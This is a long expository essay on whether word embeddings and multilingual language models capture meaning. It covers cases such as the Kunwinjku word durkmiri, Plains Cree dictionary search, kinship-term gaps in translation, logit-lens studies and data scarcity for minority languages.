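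Vectors can also represent whole sentences. In *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, Durstewitz and Buehler (2026) asked 125 people to define concepts in their own words. Even after the researchers removed the word being defined, the definitions' vectors sorted fully by concept. Predictions from the vectors about what a particular person would count as an example of a concept were right only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and a ceiling of about 89% set by how consistent people were. The vectors evidently preserve some of what a person individually means by a word, but lose a good deal of it.

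Cosine similarity is still an imperfect measure of meaning. Plisiecki (2026), in *The Prediction-Measurement Gap*, warns that the context-dependent vectors of current models mix meaning with other information, including how common a word is and whether it is capitalized. Two vectors may therefore be close for reasons unrelated to meaning. Researchers who want to know whether a model distinguishes *durkmiri* from *work* would do better to test how it uses the two words than to rely on cosine similarity alone.

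### The octopus and the coconut catapult

In *Climbing towards NLU*, the linguists Bender and Koller (2020) make the best-known argument that text alone cannot supply meaning. They define meaning as the relation between expressions and the communicative intents people use them to convey, such as informing somebody, asking for something or just being sociable. These intents concern something outside language. Understanding a sentence means recovering the intent behind it, which requires knowledge of the situation. If a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon", the listener has to realise that this means putting a hand inside the coat.

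They then imagine two English speakers stranded on separate islands, who exchange messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns to predict the replies accurately, without ever seeing anything the messages are about. It then cuts the cable and takes over one side of the conversation, and it handles small talk well. When the remaining correspondent sends instructions for a coconut catapult she has invented, the octopus can't build one or comment usefully, but it gets by with "Cool idea, great job!" Later, a bear chases her, and she asks how to make a weapon from a couple of sticks. The octopus doesn't know what bears or sticks are.

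Bender and Koller support the octopus story with evidence about children. In one experiment, infants learning English picked up distinctions between Mandarin sounds from a person who interacted with them, but not from television or radio. They also compare the octopus to a model that has read a vast amount of Java code without seeing what a program does when it runs. It would be unfair to expect such a model to run a program, and they think it is also unfair to expect a reader of pure text to know what the text is about.

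In the octopus story, Bender and Koller predict that a learner with access only to text would eventually reveal its lack of understanding. That prediction now looks wrong. When they described the bear emergency to GPT-2, an early LLM, in 2019, it replied "You're not going to get away with this!", but current chatbots give usable advice. By their definition, even a perfect reply would not count as understanding unless the octopus could connect the words to things, and it is hard to see how any performance in text could refute that. They concede that accurate translation by a model that had learned each language separately would seem to contradict them, but add that one might conclude instead that translating well doesn't require understanding.

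Bender and Koller's argument also applies to fewer systems than it used to. They accept that a model could learn some meaning from pictures or from records of interaction, and many leading models now train on images and on people's judgements of their answers. This helps less with Kunwinjku, because there can't be many captioned photographs of people clearing a ceremony ground, and the community may not want more.

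*What Large Language Models Know* (2024) goes further and blames models' factual errors on their embeddings. It argues that even a true sentence from a model is true by accident, because the vectors relate words only to other words. But it also reports that such errors became less common after people corrected the models' answers. If models with the same kind of vectors make fewer errors when trained differently, the vectors can't be the whole explanation.

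The cognitive scientists Lake and Murphy argue that a word points to a concept, which is tied to what a person sees, wants and knows about the world. Somebody who knows the word *knife* can remark that the knife on the table is dirty, ask for a butter knife because she wants one, and hand over the right object when asked. She can also understand a combination of words she has never heard before, and change her beliefs when told that knives go on the right. Lake and Murphy thought the models of the time were good at predicting which words people find similar but lacked most of what these activities require. They tested GPT-2 and BERT, which are long obsolete, and today's models are much better at following instructions and interpreting new phrases. Their list of abilities is still useful because a similarity score does not distinguish between them.

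The rangers at Kabulwarnamyo laughed at the phrase "language work". To find it funny, they had to interpret an unfamiliar combination of words and compare it with what they had seen, which was two men drinking tea. A model trained on enough Kunwinjku text might well learn that the phrase was odd, but it would also need information about the two men drinking tea to get the joke.

### Meaning as a role among other concepts

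Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the assumption that a word gets its meaning from the things it refers to. "Justice" has no object to point at, and "perpetual motion machine" can't have one. Even an ordinary term like "postage stamp" doesn't depend on any particular object. People can imagine stamps made of glass, stamps too small to see, or stamps that intelligent ants make out of scent. They have never considered most of these possibilities, so they can't have learned the word by memorising what it applies to. Very roughly, something is a postage stamp because a person pays for it and attaches it to a letter to get the letter delivered. The word's meaning lies in its connections with paying, letters and delivery, which philosophers call its conceptual role.

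If this is right, a model that has learned such connections has part of the meaning, even if it could not pick out a stamp on a table. Piantadosi and Hill argue that text contains clues to conceptual roles because people's concepts shaped it, much as the Moon's movements contain clues to gravity. One of their examples is colour. Researchers found that a model trained only on text arranged its vectors for colour words in much the same pattern as the colours themselves. Later work showed that a few examples were enough to line up a model's arrangement with real colours, so the model already had most of the structure.

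The theory fits *durkmiri* fairly well, since much of what distinguishes the word from "work" is its connection with ancestors, kin and obligations, and nobody can point to that connection. The theory also undermines the argument that a vector must miss a word's meaning because it contains only relations. A critic who accepts the theory would have to show that a particular model has learned the wrong relations, or too few.

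Piantadosi and Hill think that models have only part of human meaning. They treat reference as one optional part of a word's role, and accept that models lack knowledge of the goals and desires that lead people to choose their words. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) adds that conceptual role has traditionally required both similarity between representations and a learner who can draw appropriate inferences and combine concepts correctly. Human-like geometry of the kind Kozlowski and colleagues found is therefore encouraging but not sufficient. According to *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), even theories that explain meaning through inference require some contact with the world, such as someone pointing and saying "this is a cat".

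Another reply accepts that reference matters but denies that each speaker has to establish it personally. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises an argument for this view by Mandelkern and Linzen. Most people can talk about the Andromeda galaxy without having observed it because their community has a history of using the name. An LLM learns from what that community has written, so it may inherit the reference in much the same way. The survey also cites Ellie Pavlick, who thinks researchers should study models' representations to settle the matter rather than rely on thought experiments alone. In a 2022 questionnaire, about half of the language-processing researchers who responded agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

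The argument from inheritance is more convincing for English than for Kunwinjku. The written uses of *galaxy* trace back to astronomers and to a vast number of writers who learned the word from others and corrected each other. A small collection of Kunwinjku text might include Bird's early attempts at the language, and a model trained on it would then inherit his misuse of *durkmiri* without the laughter that corrected it.

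### What embeddings inherit from structural linguistics

The idea that words get their meaning from each other is older than Harris and is central to structural linguistics, an early twentieth-century school that treated a language as a system of signs. Arseniev-Koehler asks which of three of the school's premises embeddings share: that meaning is relational, that a single coherent system underlies the varied ways people use words, and that one can study this system as it stands at a given moment.

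Embeddings are relational, since a vector can be interpreted only by comparing it with others. But Arseniev-Koehler distinguishes two readings of the distributional hypothesis. On the weak reading, a word's meaning, whatever that is, correlates with how people use the word. On the strong reading, the pattern of use is the meaning. Quesada's charge of reduction applies only to people who accept the strong reading, and an engineer can build a translator without accepting it. Embeddings can also be learned from more than text. In one experiment, word2vec trained on text placed *apple* closest to words like *pear* and *fruit*, but a version that also learned from sounds placed it closest to *bite* and *snack*.

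The premise of coherence is more problematic. Older embeddings average a word's uses across every sense, writer and region in the collection. The vectors in LLMs distinguish senses by the surrounding words, but according to Arseniev-Koehler they still can't fully account for differences that depend on who is speaking, where and why. For example, people of different ages and neighbourhoods understand *awesome* differently. This limitation is more serious for Kunwinjku kin terms. A model could account for how two speakers are related if someone wrote it down, but family members seldom explain this to each other.

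Developers usually stop adjusting the vectors when training ends, so the vectors are a snapshot of the language in the training text. Arseniev-Koehler does not think this is inevitable, because programs like word2vec revise their vectors with every passage they process and could keep doing so as usage changes.

Arseniev-Koehler also questions the practice of looking for pairs of opposites in embeddings, which researchers took from structuralism. Measurements along a line from *man* to *woman* match people's judgements well, but similar measurements for race do not. The 28 scales that Kozlowski and colleagues used were all pairs of opposites, so their study could detect only meanings that fit such a scale. A duty to particular relatives may not fit one, because it has no obvious opposite.

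Scholars of language and culture have also described meaning in geometric terms. Castelle's *Sapir's Thought-Grooves and Whorf's Tensors* points out that Edward Sapir and Benjamin Lee Whorf, who are famous for arguing that languages influence how people think, both did so. In 1924 Sapir compared passing from one language to another with changing from one geometrical system of reference to another. Both systems can locate the same point, but they approach it so differently that a person's sense of orientation changes. Whorf imagined a "hyperspace" of patterned relations that would unite language with mathematics and music.

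Castelle's short paper relies on the resemblance between these passages and how current models work, though Sapir, at least, was offering an analogy. Still, the passages show that two people who took cultural difference very seriously saw nothing reductive in describing meaning as a system of relations. In Castelle's view, the models lack a body, the ability to change with experience, and social action, which includes gesture and ritual. Firth included much the same things in his context of situation.

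### What was never written down

A model can sometimes infer things that no text states, as the research on colour suggests, but only if the text contains some trace of them. Knowledge that people pass on only by talking and showing leaves no trace in text unless somebody writes about it. People also deliberately keep some knowledge secret, so even a perfect transcript of Bird's tours would omit it, and more data of the same kind would not supply it.

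Developers could record more of the context that is usually lost. Brunila and LaViolette describe models that have separate vectors for different periods or communities, and others that represent the speaker or the setting in the same vector space as the words. With good labels, a model might learn that only the elders of a certain clan tell a certain story.

A language model could have information about who holds authority over a story without having that authority itself. An elder's right to tell the story comes from the elder's place among other people and their acceptance of that right. A model that has learned the story can repeat it to anyone who asks. A developer can program the system to refuse, but the developer then decides who may hear the story, unless the community controls the system.

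## Does a vector space shared by many languages erase concepts that English lacks?

A model that can write Hungarian or Swahili has usually learned it together with English and dozens of other languages, and it represents them all in one vector space. Critics suspect that such a space forces every language into the categories of English. It does in some systems, such as a search tool for Plains Cree (an Indigenous language of western Canada) whose developers computed each Cree word's vector from its English definition. But sharing a space need not have this effect, and researchers have used shared spaces to find concepts that one language has a word for and another doesn't. Current models seem to lose many distinctions later, when they produce a word.

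### How languages come to share a space

Researchers at first trained a separate set of vectors for each language and then lined the sets up. Jung, Cohen and Bergen (2026), in *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs*, set out a common method, which starts from a list of known translations. The vectors of the listed words in one language form the rows of a table X, and the vectors of their translations form the rows of a table Y. A program then looks for the W that brings XW as close as possible to Y:

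W* = argmin ‖XW − Y‖

W can only rotate or reflect the space, so it preserves the distances between words of the same language. If words are arranged in much the same way in both languages, words that weren't on the list also end up near their translations.

The fit is worse where languages divide meanings differently. Hungarian has *báty* for an elder brother and *öcs* for a younger one, but no everyday word that covers both. Suppose after the rotation *báty* is at (1, 0.5), *öcs* is at (1, −0.5) and the English *brother* is at (1, 0). (These coordinates are invented, and real vectors have hundreds.) *Brother* then has a cosine of 0.89 with both Hungarian words. Another rotation could bring it closer to one, but only by moving it away from the other. A program that translated *brother* by looking for the nearest Hungarian word would need another way to break the tie, perhaps by choosing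 the more common word.

LLMs don't need the lining-up step. One network processes the tokens of every language with the same parameters. It has too few parameters to learn each language separately, so training favours solutions that work for several languages. As a result, words with similar uses tend to get similar vectors, whatever their language.

A shared vector space makes cross-lingual transfer possible, and small languages have the most to gain. The largest collection of Plains Cree text has about 150,000 words, too few to learn good vectors from on their own. The English vectors in the Cree search tool came from about 100 billion words of news.

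Transfer relies on an "implicit assumption of sameness across languages", as Khishigsuren, Bella and colleagues (2022) call it in *Using Linguistic Typology to Enrich Multilingual Lexicons*. They accept that languages share many concepts, since translation would otherwise be impossible. The assumption is misleading only for concepts that languages don't share, so it matters how common those are.

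Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020) used embeddings to compare 1,010 meanings in 41 languages, checking whether a word's neighbours in one language corresponded to the neighbours of its translation in another. Words for numbers, quantities and kin matched best, while words for natural kinds, common actions and artefacts matched much less well. Jung and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that emotion words align less well than words in other domains. Languages matched more closely when they were geographically close, historically related or spoken by similar cultures. Embeddings can therefore record cultural differences, at least when each language's vectors come from its own text.

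Kin terms matched surprisingly well, given that they are the standard example of words that don't translate. This is probably because comparing neighbours is a coarse test. A word for an elder brother and a word for any brother both appear near words for mothers and sisters, so they can have similar neighbours and still differ in meaning.

### Elder and younger brothers

A lexical gap is a concept that has a word in one language and none in another. *Lexical Diversity in Kinship Across Languages and Dialects* (Khalilia, Bella and colleagues, 2023) shows how differently languages name siblings. In this selection from its data, a dash marks a gap.

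| | English | Hungarian | Japanese | Javanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sibling | *sibling* | *testvér* | – | *sedulur* |
| brother | *brother* | – | – | – |
| elder brother | – | *báty* | *ani* | *kangmas* |
| younger brother | – | *öcs* | *otōto* | – |
| younger sibling | – | *kistestvér* | – | *adhi* |

Whether a language has a gap depends partly on how a gap is defined. Jung and colleagues count a concept as a gap if the language has no single word for it, so English has a gap for "elder brother". Khishigsuren and colleagues also accept fixed phrases, so they count "elder brother" as an English term but "father's elder brother" as a gap. Northern Sámi has a word for that relative, *eahki*, and separate words for a father's younger brother and a mother's brother.

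Khishigsuren and colleagues used Wiktionary, an anthropological survey of kin terms, and speakers of ten languages to catalogue differences in kinship vocabulary. The catalogue covers 198 kinship concepts and records 37,370 gaps, where a language has no word for a concept, across 699 languages. Many of the gaps were inferred by rule. Speakers checked a sample of these from eight languages and found 99.7% correct.

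They then used the catalogue to test Google Translate, giving it the sentence "My brother is three years younger than me" in December 2021. The Russian translation was right, because Russian has a general word for a brother. The Hungarian, Japanese and Mongolian translations used the word for an elder brother, which contradicts "three years younger". The Korean translation had the same error and also implied that the speaker was male, because Korean men and women use different words for an elder brother.

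For a larger test, they adapted 50 sentences containing kin terms from a collection of British English and translated them into the same five languages. They scored each translation by counting steps in a hierarchy of concepts, with zero for a perfect match. "Elder brother" is one step from "brother" and two from "younger brother".

| Target language | Gaps | Average distance, sentences with gaps | Average distance, all sentences |
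|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 6 | 1.00 | 0.34 |
| Japanese | 13 | 1.06 | 0.38 |
| Korean | 12 | 1.58 | 0.90 |
| Hungarian | 19 | 1.31 | 1.06 |
| Mongolian | 12 | 1.33 | 1.12 |

Khishigsuren and colleagues conclude that gaps are a weak point of machine translation, since sentences with gaps scored worse in every language. But the scoring partly guarantees that result, because if the target language has no word for a concept, any single word the translator chooses must be at least one step away. The Russian and Japanese scores for gap sentences are therefore about as good as they could be. Google Translate was evidently bad at Mongolian kin terms in general. If each gap was in a separate sentence, the 38 Mongolian sentences without gaps must have averaged about 1.05, although a perfect translation of those would have scored zero. The "brother" sentence is better evidence that gaps cause trouble,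 because the correct word existed in all four languages and the sentence contained enough information to choose it.

An English sentence sometimes lacks information that its translation needs. To translate "My brother called" into Japanese, a human or machine translator has to find out whether the brother is older or younger, or else guess. No change to the vectors would supply that information.

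### Recognising a word and producing it

Current models still have trouble with kin terms even when the prompt states the exact relationship. Pardasani and Singh (2026), in *Recognized but Not Produced*, asked five open models to write birthday greetings and wedding invitations in Hindi, Tamil and Korean. The English prompts spelled out 25 relationships, such as "father's elder brother". Each model made 462 attempts, and a program checked whether each message contained an accepted term in the right script. The best model, GLM-5.1, succeeded 72% of the time, and the worst, Llama-3.3-70B, 24%.

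Pardasani and Singh also gave two of the models a four-option multiple-choice test on the same relationships. GPT-OSS-120B chose correctly in 91% of the cases it answered but produced an accepted term in only 36% of its attempts to write messages for the same cases. Llama-3.3-70B scored 78% and 24%. If the models had merged these relatives into "uncle" and "grandmother", they would probably have done worse on the multiple-choice test.

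However, the multiple-choice test was much easier, because the wrong options didn't include close alternatives, such as the word for the equivalent relative on the other side of the family. A model could often rule out the wrong options with only a rough idea of the word's meaning, so Pardasani and Singh don't claim that the models' knowledge of the words is intact. Llama's score was also low partly for a reason unrelated to kinship: it wrote in Latin letters in all 162 attempts at Korean, which the program counted as failure.

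Many of the other errors look like lost distinctions. In about half of all failures, the message contained a different kin term from the list. For example, GPT-OSS-120B used the Hindi word for a father's mother when the prompt specified a mother's mother. Across the five models, Hindi terms for relatives on the father's side had a success rate 43 percentage points higher than the matching terms for the mother's side. The difference was only 4 points in Korean. It was 9 points in Tamil, even though most of these pairs share one word in that language, so small differences may be noise.

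English can't fully explain the Hindi result, because *grandmother* applies equally to both sides of the family. The models may have preferred whichever Hindi word was more common in their training text. The scoring also doesn't account for how people address their relatives, who might not expect the full term in a birthday greeting. Even so, the spread from 24% to 72% suggests that a multilingual model can learn to use words that English lacks.

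### Finding gaps with embeddings

Jung and colleagues tested whether a shared vector space erases the difference between words that have a translation and words that don't. If it does, both kinds should have equally close neighbours in the other language. They examined Korean and English emotion adjectives, using a dictionary in which people had marked 19 Korean and 27 English words as having no single-word equivalent.

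They put each adjective into the sentence "I am X", or its Korean counterpart, and took its vector from models trained on Korean and English. Then they measured how similar the adjective was to its nearest neighbour in the other language, correcting for words that are close to everything. They repeated this in 4,000 versions of the space, which differed in the model, the layer, the mathematical treatment and the sample of ordinary words. Gap words tended to have weaker matches than ordinary words in 94% of the versions for Korean and 97% for English.

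A program trained on these similarity scores flagged 18 of the 19 Korean gap words and 26 of the 27 English ones. It missed *lovesick*, possibly because the word is a compound. It also missed a Korean adjective with two meanings, only one of which lacks an English equivalent. The program wrongly flagged a fair number of words that do have translations. Given a random gap word and a random ordinary word, it would rate the gap word as more likely to be a gap 81% of the time for Korean and 76% for English. Jung and colleagues recommend using the method to shorten the list of words that bilingual experts have to check.

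This is good evidence that a shared space need not erase concepts that one of its languages lacks. It is weaker evidence about small languages, because Korean has a great deal of text and Jung and colleagues deliberately chose models that had only two languages to learn. In a language with little text, a weak match could also occur because the model learned the word badly.

### Cree words with English vectors

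The Plains Cree dictionary is a much clearer case of loss. Arppe, Neitsch and colleagues (2023), in *Finding words that aren't there*, describe how they added embeddings to the search function of *itwêwina*, an online dictionary with about 22,000 Cree headwords at the time and roughly 20,000 searches a month. They took word2vec vectors trained on English news and added up the vectors of the words in each English definition. The Cree word *osâwastotin*, defined as "yellow hat", therefore got this vector:

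v(*osâwastotin*) = v(*yellow*) + v(*hat*)

When somebody searches in English, the program computes a vector for the query in the same way and ranks the definitions by their cosine similarity to it. The ranking does not depend on how Cree speakers use the words. Arppe and colleagues had used such vectors in 2021 to group Cree words by meaning, and found that people could improve the groups considerably by adjusting them.

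A word's vector lacks anything that its definition leaves out. The Cree verb *nôtamiskwêw* means "s/he hunts beavers", while *êskêw* means to make a hole in the ice to hunt beaver or to break up a beaver lodge. Their vectors differ because their dictionary definitions differ. If both had been defined as "s/he hunts beavers", their vectors would have been identical, with a cosine of 1, however differently Cree speakers used the verbs. The vectors also lose any meaning that depends on word order, because the program only adds together the vectors of the words in each definition.

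The vectors also bring in associations from English. A search for "administration" produced entries about bushes among the top ten results in the Plains Cree, Arapaho and Northern Haida dictionaries, because the news articles used to train the vectors often mentioned the Bush administration. Arppe and colleagues also warn that presenting words together because their English counterparts are related could give the words new connotations by analogy with English. *Locomotive* and *train*, for example, are closely related in English but may not be in every language.

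The method mainly gave dictionary users results where there had been none. Many common English words don't occur in any of the Cree definitions, so searches for them used to fail. Arppe and colleagues tried 26 such words. English-speaking annotators judged the top Cree result to be good for 18 of them, fair for 3 and poor for 5. "Attorney" led to a word for a band councillor, judge or lawyer, and "PDF" to a word for a book, letter or written document. "Percent" led to a word for seventy-five cents. Northern Haida, whose dictionary is much smaller, had only 5 good results. On a separate test of 549 core vocabulary items, a measure of how often the desired entries reached the top ten rose from 0.61 to 0.70.

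Nobody asked users whether they learned more Cree or used it more as a result, and the annotators could judge only whether the English definitions suited the English queries. But matching definitions to queries is most of what a search function has to do for an English speaker looking for a Cree word. The dictionary still displays the full definition, so a distinction missing from the vectors can still appear on the page, and people who search in Cree get matches based on the form of the word. The same vectors would do more damage in a translator or chatbot, which might choose between two Cree words without showing users the distinction between them.

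### Do models work through English?

LLMs learn from text in each language, so their vectors don't depend on English definitions. But the models might still convert everything into English before answering. Researchers look for signs of this with the logit lens, a way of reading a model's intermediate layers.

A typical model revises its vectors in about 30 layers. After the last layer, it multiplies the final vector, h, by a table, U, that has one row for each token in its vocabulary. The result is a score for every possible next token. The logit lens applies the same table to the vector from an earlier layer, ℓ:

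scores at layer ℓ = U h_ℓ

The highest-scoring token is roughly what the model would write next if it stopped at that layer. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) reports that Wendler and colleagues used this method in 2024 and found that, during translation, the intermediate layers often corresponded to English tokens before shifting to the output language. Schut, Gal and Farquhar added another kind of evidence in 2025 by showing that inserting English representations into a model could improve its performance.

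Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, found something similar in models that solve mathematical problems step by step. They compared 11 languages, including Swahili and Telugu. Across these languages, the correct answer emerged through the model's layers in broadly the same way as in English. The match with English was closest for languages with a lot of training text and for problems the model solved correctly.

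How much English dominates depends on training. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (Trinley, Nakai et al., 2025) compared three models on translation between 13 languages. Llama 3.1, trained mostly on English, showed strong English signals until the last layers. A version of Llama 2 adapted with large amounts of Chinese text showed mostly Chinese signals, even when translating from English. Aya-23, trained on a more balanced mix of languages, activated several languages at once, including Japanese when translating from English to Chinese, but English was still the strongest.

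*Separating Syntax from Language* found English-like middle layers in Llama 3 and Aya Expanse, but none in mGPT, a small model whose training text had no dominant language. In another experiment, Llama 3 translated "green car" from English into French, but with its vectors at one layer replaced by those from a run in which it was translating "red chair" into Dutch. French puts the noun first here, while Dutch puts the adjective first. With the swap at layer 14, the model wrote the French for "green" instead of "car", so it had adopted only the Dutch word order. With the swap at layer 17 or later it wrote the Dutch for "green", and from layer 19 the Dutch for "red". In eight of nine combinations of model and sentence type, word order changed first as the swap moved to later layers, then language, then concept, though the effect on word order alone was usually modest. Models evidently keep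 a concept partly separate from the language they will express it in.

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reached a similar conclusion in 2025 by tracing circuits in one of its Claude models. The model used many of the same internal features to give the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. These shared features had stronger direct links to English output words than to words in other languages, which may explain why English appears in the middle layers even when the representation is fairly neutral. *Separating Syntax from Language* also cites Harrasse and colleagues (2025), who found that models develop shared representations largely regardless of the mix of languages they train on.

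These findings conflict less than the phrase "thinking in English" suggests. The logit lens can only describe an intermediate vector by listing output tokens. If the top token is *apple*, the model may have translated its input into English, or it may have a general concept of apples for which *apple* is the nearest label. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the lens is an imperfect probe, partly because each layer's vector mixes several kinds of information. Replacing vectors, as the Llama 3 experiment did, gives better evidence of what the model uses.

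The lens has a more basic limitation for lexical gaps, such as English's lack of a single token for an elder brother. If the lens showed *brother* in the middle layers of a model translating from Japanese, researchers couldn't tell whether the model had lost the information that the brother is older or kept it in a part of the vector that no English token expresses.

The experiments also used the wrong kind of words to answer this question. Trinley and colleagues' prompts used words such as *ant*, *cloud* and *book*, Liu and colleagues' models worked out numerical answers, and the Llama 3 experiment used cars and chairs. All of these have straightforward equivalents in the languages tested, so a model could handle them through English without losing anything. A direct test would follow a word such as *báty* through the layers and check whether the model still had the information about age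 when it began to write in a third language.

### English constructions in other languages

Languages also differ in how they put a sentence together, and English can influence that too. French speakers "play of the cello" (*je joue du violoncelle*), and the Japanese equivalent of "I have a fly in my eye" is roughly "a fly is entering eye". Second-language teachers call it interference when learners carry over a pattern from their first language that doesn't belong in the new one. *I play of the cello* (Nakai, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CALQUE, a test of whether LLMs do the same with patterns from English.

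The test covers sentences about body parts, everyday activities and sensory experiences in English, German, Swedish, French, Portuguese, Chinese and Japanese. In each of its 5,583 pairs, one sentence uses the language's own pattern and the other copies a pattern from another language. A French pair, for example, sets *je joue du violoncelle* against the English-style *je joue le violoncelle*, while English pairs include wrong choices such as "I play of the cello". Native speakers confirmed that the sentence with their language's own pattern was better. Nakai and colleagues then calculated which sentence had the higher probability under each of 39 models, after adjusting for length and word frequency.

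Models trained mainly on English recognised the native pattern much more reliably in English than in the other languages. Models with a stronger focus on another language did better in that language than in other non-English ones, but most of the 39 models still did best in English. Larger models did hardly any better than small ones. The English-centred models, even those from different companies, also tended to do badly on the same sentences, which suggests a common cause in their training.

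A model might do worse in Japanese because it is less proficient in the language. Nakai and colleagues tested this explanation by writing Japanese sentences that copied patterns from German, Swedish, French, Portuguese and Chinese. The models were often worse at rejecting Japanese sentences that copied English patterns than at rejecting these. This comparison is the strongest part of the study because every test sentence was in Japanese and only the source of the copied pattern changed.

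The Japanese comparison is also the only one of its kind in the study, and one person made most of the judgements in each language. All seven languages are large ones with long written traditions, so the results don't directly show what happens in minority languages, although a model that has seen less of a language would presumably be more prone to interference. Nakai and colleagues couldn't separate the influence of English from that of translated training text, which may already contain English patterns. They measured the probability the models assigned to sentences written by other people, which doesn't show how often the models would write such sentences themselves. Most of the copied patterns would leave the meaning clear. A reader of *je joue le violoncelle* would still know which instrument the speaker plays, but would notice that the French was odd.

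### Bias as an injustice

Helm, Bella and colleagues (2023), in *Diversity and Language Technology*, argue that errors like these do people an injustice. They call the cause techno-linguistic bias, meaning that a technology's design represents some languages less accurately, so their speakers have to simplify or adapt what they say. This differs from a lack of technology, because a company could add a thousand languages to its translator and make the bias worse if every one had to fit categories made for English.

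Two examples from Helm and colleagues show how going through English can erase distinctions that English lacks. Many multilingual dictionaries for computers link words through the English meanings in WordNet, a database from Princeton University. Swahili and Japanese both have separate words for cooked and uncooked rice, but the link between them passes through the single English word *rice*, so the difference is lost. Translation programs have a similar problem when they use English as an intermediate step between two other languages. French and Italian both distinguish male from female cousins, but when Helm and colleagues translated a French sentence about a female cousin into Italian, the translation referred to a male cousin.

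The philosopher Miranda Fricker introduced the idea of epistemic injustice to describe wrongs done to people in their capacity as knowers. One form, hermeneutical injustice, occurs when people are disadvantaged because their society lacks the concepts to make sense of their experience. Helm and colleagues apply this to technology that can express only the concepts of dominant groups. They also blame the way researchers work. At the leading conference on language processing, 83% of the papers accepted between 2013 and 2021 were about English, and researchers who work on small languages gain more recognition for covering a hundred of them at once than for getting one right.

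One objection is that Swahili speakers still have their words and concepts for rice even if the machine lacks them, whereas Fricker's victims themselves lack a concept that would help them understand or explain what happens to them. The argument is more convincing where speakers can reach others only through the machine, for example if an office accepts requests only through a translation system that can't express what they mean. Helm and colleagues provide no such cases and no evidence from speakers. They concede that the effects are hard to identify precisely, because they expect the harm at the level of whole systems rather than individuals.

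Their account of the cause is also uneven. They define the bias as a matter of design rather than scarce data, and translation through English fits that definition well. But they attribute the "brother" error to word frequencies in the training text, which are a property of the data. Better training might therefore fix this error without any change to the design. A translation system that properly uses the words "younger than me" can produce the right Hungarian word even if English remains its strongest language.

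### A store of concepts with room for gaps

Helm and colleagues' group has developed an alternative, the Universal Knowledge Core, a database of more than 1,000 languages. Khalilia and colleagues describe its two layers. The upper layer contains concepts, each of which must have a word in at least one language, not necessarily English. The lower layer contains a vocabulary for each language, which links its words to the concepts and records where a word is missing. A language can also have concepts of its own that nobody has tried to fit into the upper layer. A program that used the database to translate *báty* into English would find that English has no word for the concept and could write "elder brother" instead of just *brother*.

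Khalilia and colleagues extended the existing data with help from speakers of seven Arabic dialects and three languages of Indonesia. They collected 223 kin terms and 1,619 gaps, and had to add 22 missing concepts. Some of the gaps were words that one Arabic dialect has and another lacks. Algerian Arabic has a word for a younger brother, *maazoozi*, with no equivalent in Gulf Arabic, so a database with a single entry for "Arabic" would have hidden the difference.

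The database depends partly on English. Part of its upper layer comes from the Princeton WordNet, which Helm and colleagues criticise. Khishigsuren and colleagues also used English descriptions of the concepts when they asked speakers of ten languages about kin terms, and all the speakers were fluent in English. People who answer a list of questions in English can easily say which items their language lacks, but they are less likely to mention a distinction that is not on the list.

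Kinship is also an unusually easy subject for such a database, because sex, age and descent define most of the relationships. Jung and colleagues point out that there is no agreed hierarchy of emotions, which is why they used embeddings. A database could include an entry for *durkmiri*, the Kunwinjku word for ceremonial and other physical labour, and record that English has no word for it. But someone who knows the word would have to write the entry, and the same is true of every such word in thousands of languages.

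It is also unclear how much the database would improve translation. Khishigsuren and colleagues used their kinship data to measure Google Translate's mistakes but didn't test whether a translator with access to the data would make fewer.

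## Why does the same technology serve minority languages worse?

Developers usually start with much less text in a minority language than in French or Japanese, although a model centred on English serves those languages less well too. Software then loses more of the minority-language text when it sorts web pages by language and removes apparent junk. The tokeniser, which splits text into tokens, cuts the words in ways that suit other languages, and the model has to divide its capacity among dozens of languages. Few speakers have written tests that would show how much damage this does.

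### Finding text on the web

*Goldfish* (Chang, Arnett and colleagues, 2024) points out that the training text of the multilingual model XGLM included 71 GB of Norwegian and 0.01 GB of Quechua, a group of Andean languages with more native speakers than Norwegian. The 1.61 TB of training text for BLOOM, another multilingual model, included 0.07 MB (perhaps 12,000 words) of Akan, a West African language with 8.1 million native speakers.

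Developers also have to recognise the text that does exist. Language identification programs compare the letter sequences on a page with samples of each language and pick the most likely match. Even a very accurate program can fail badly on a rare language. Suppose, in a made-up example, that 10,000 of a billion web pages are in some small language. The program recognises 95% of those pages but also gives the same label to one in every 10,000 other pages. It would label 9,500 pages correctly and about 100,000 wrongly, so only about 9% of the labelled pages would be in that language. A stricter program would make fewer such mistakes but would also miss more real pages.

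Chang and colleagues consider automatic language identification unreliable for minority languages, so they looked for collections that people had made for particular languages instead. For 106 languages, they gathered more text than is in FineWeb2, a large multilingual collection drawn from the web. Some of the shortage of text in minority languages therefore comes from how developers search for it.

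Quality filters can remove good text too. A developer might discard pages with unusually long words, or pages that don't resemble a reference text such as an encyclopedia. Rules tuned on English could reject ordinary writing in a language that builds long words, or in one whose few websites are nothing like an encyclopedia.

### Are there 2,000 "invisible giants"?

Khanna and Li (2025), in *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe*, tried to measure the mismatch between speakers and online text for 7,613 languages. They gave each language a score for "vitality", based on its number of speakers and whether people pass it on and use it in institutions. A second score, for "digitality", combined its presence on web pages, Wikipedia, the model-sharing site Hugging Face and language archives. They then split each score at the median to get four groups:

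| Group | Vitality | Digitality | Share of languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongholds | high | high | 33% |
| Digital echoes | low | high | 6% |
| Fading voices | low | low | 36% |
| Invisible giants | high | low | 27% |

Khanna and Li describe the invisible giants as about 2,000 languages with millions of speakers but almost no digital presence. Their description of the groups can't be quite right. The groups' shares of languages add up to 102%, more than rounding would normally produce. Strongholds and invisible giants are both described as above the median for vitality, but together they make up 60% of the languages, and no more than half can be above the median.

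The claim of "millions of speakers" is also doubtful. A language only has to be in the upper half for vitality to count as a giant, and by Ethnologue's figures the median oral language in vigorous everyday use has 12,900 speakers. Khanna and Li give no list or count to show that 2,000 languages have more than a million speakers.

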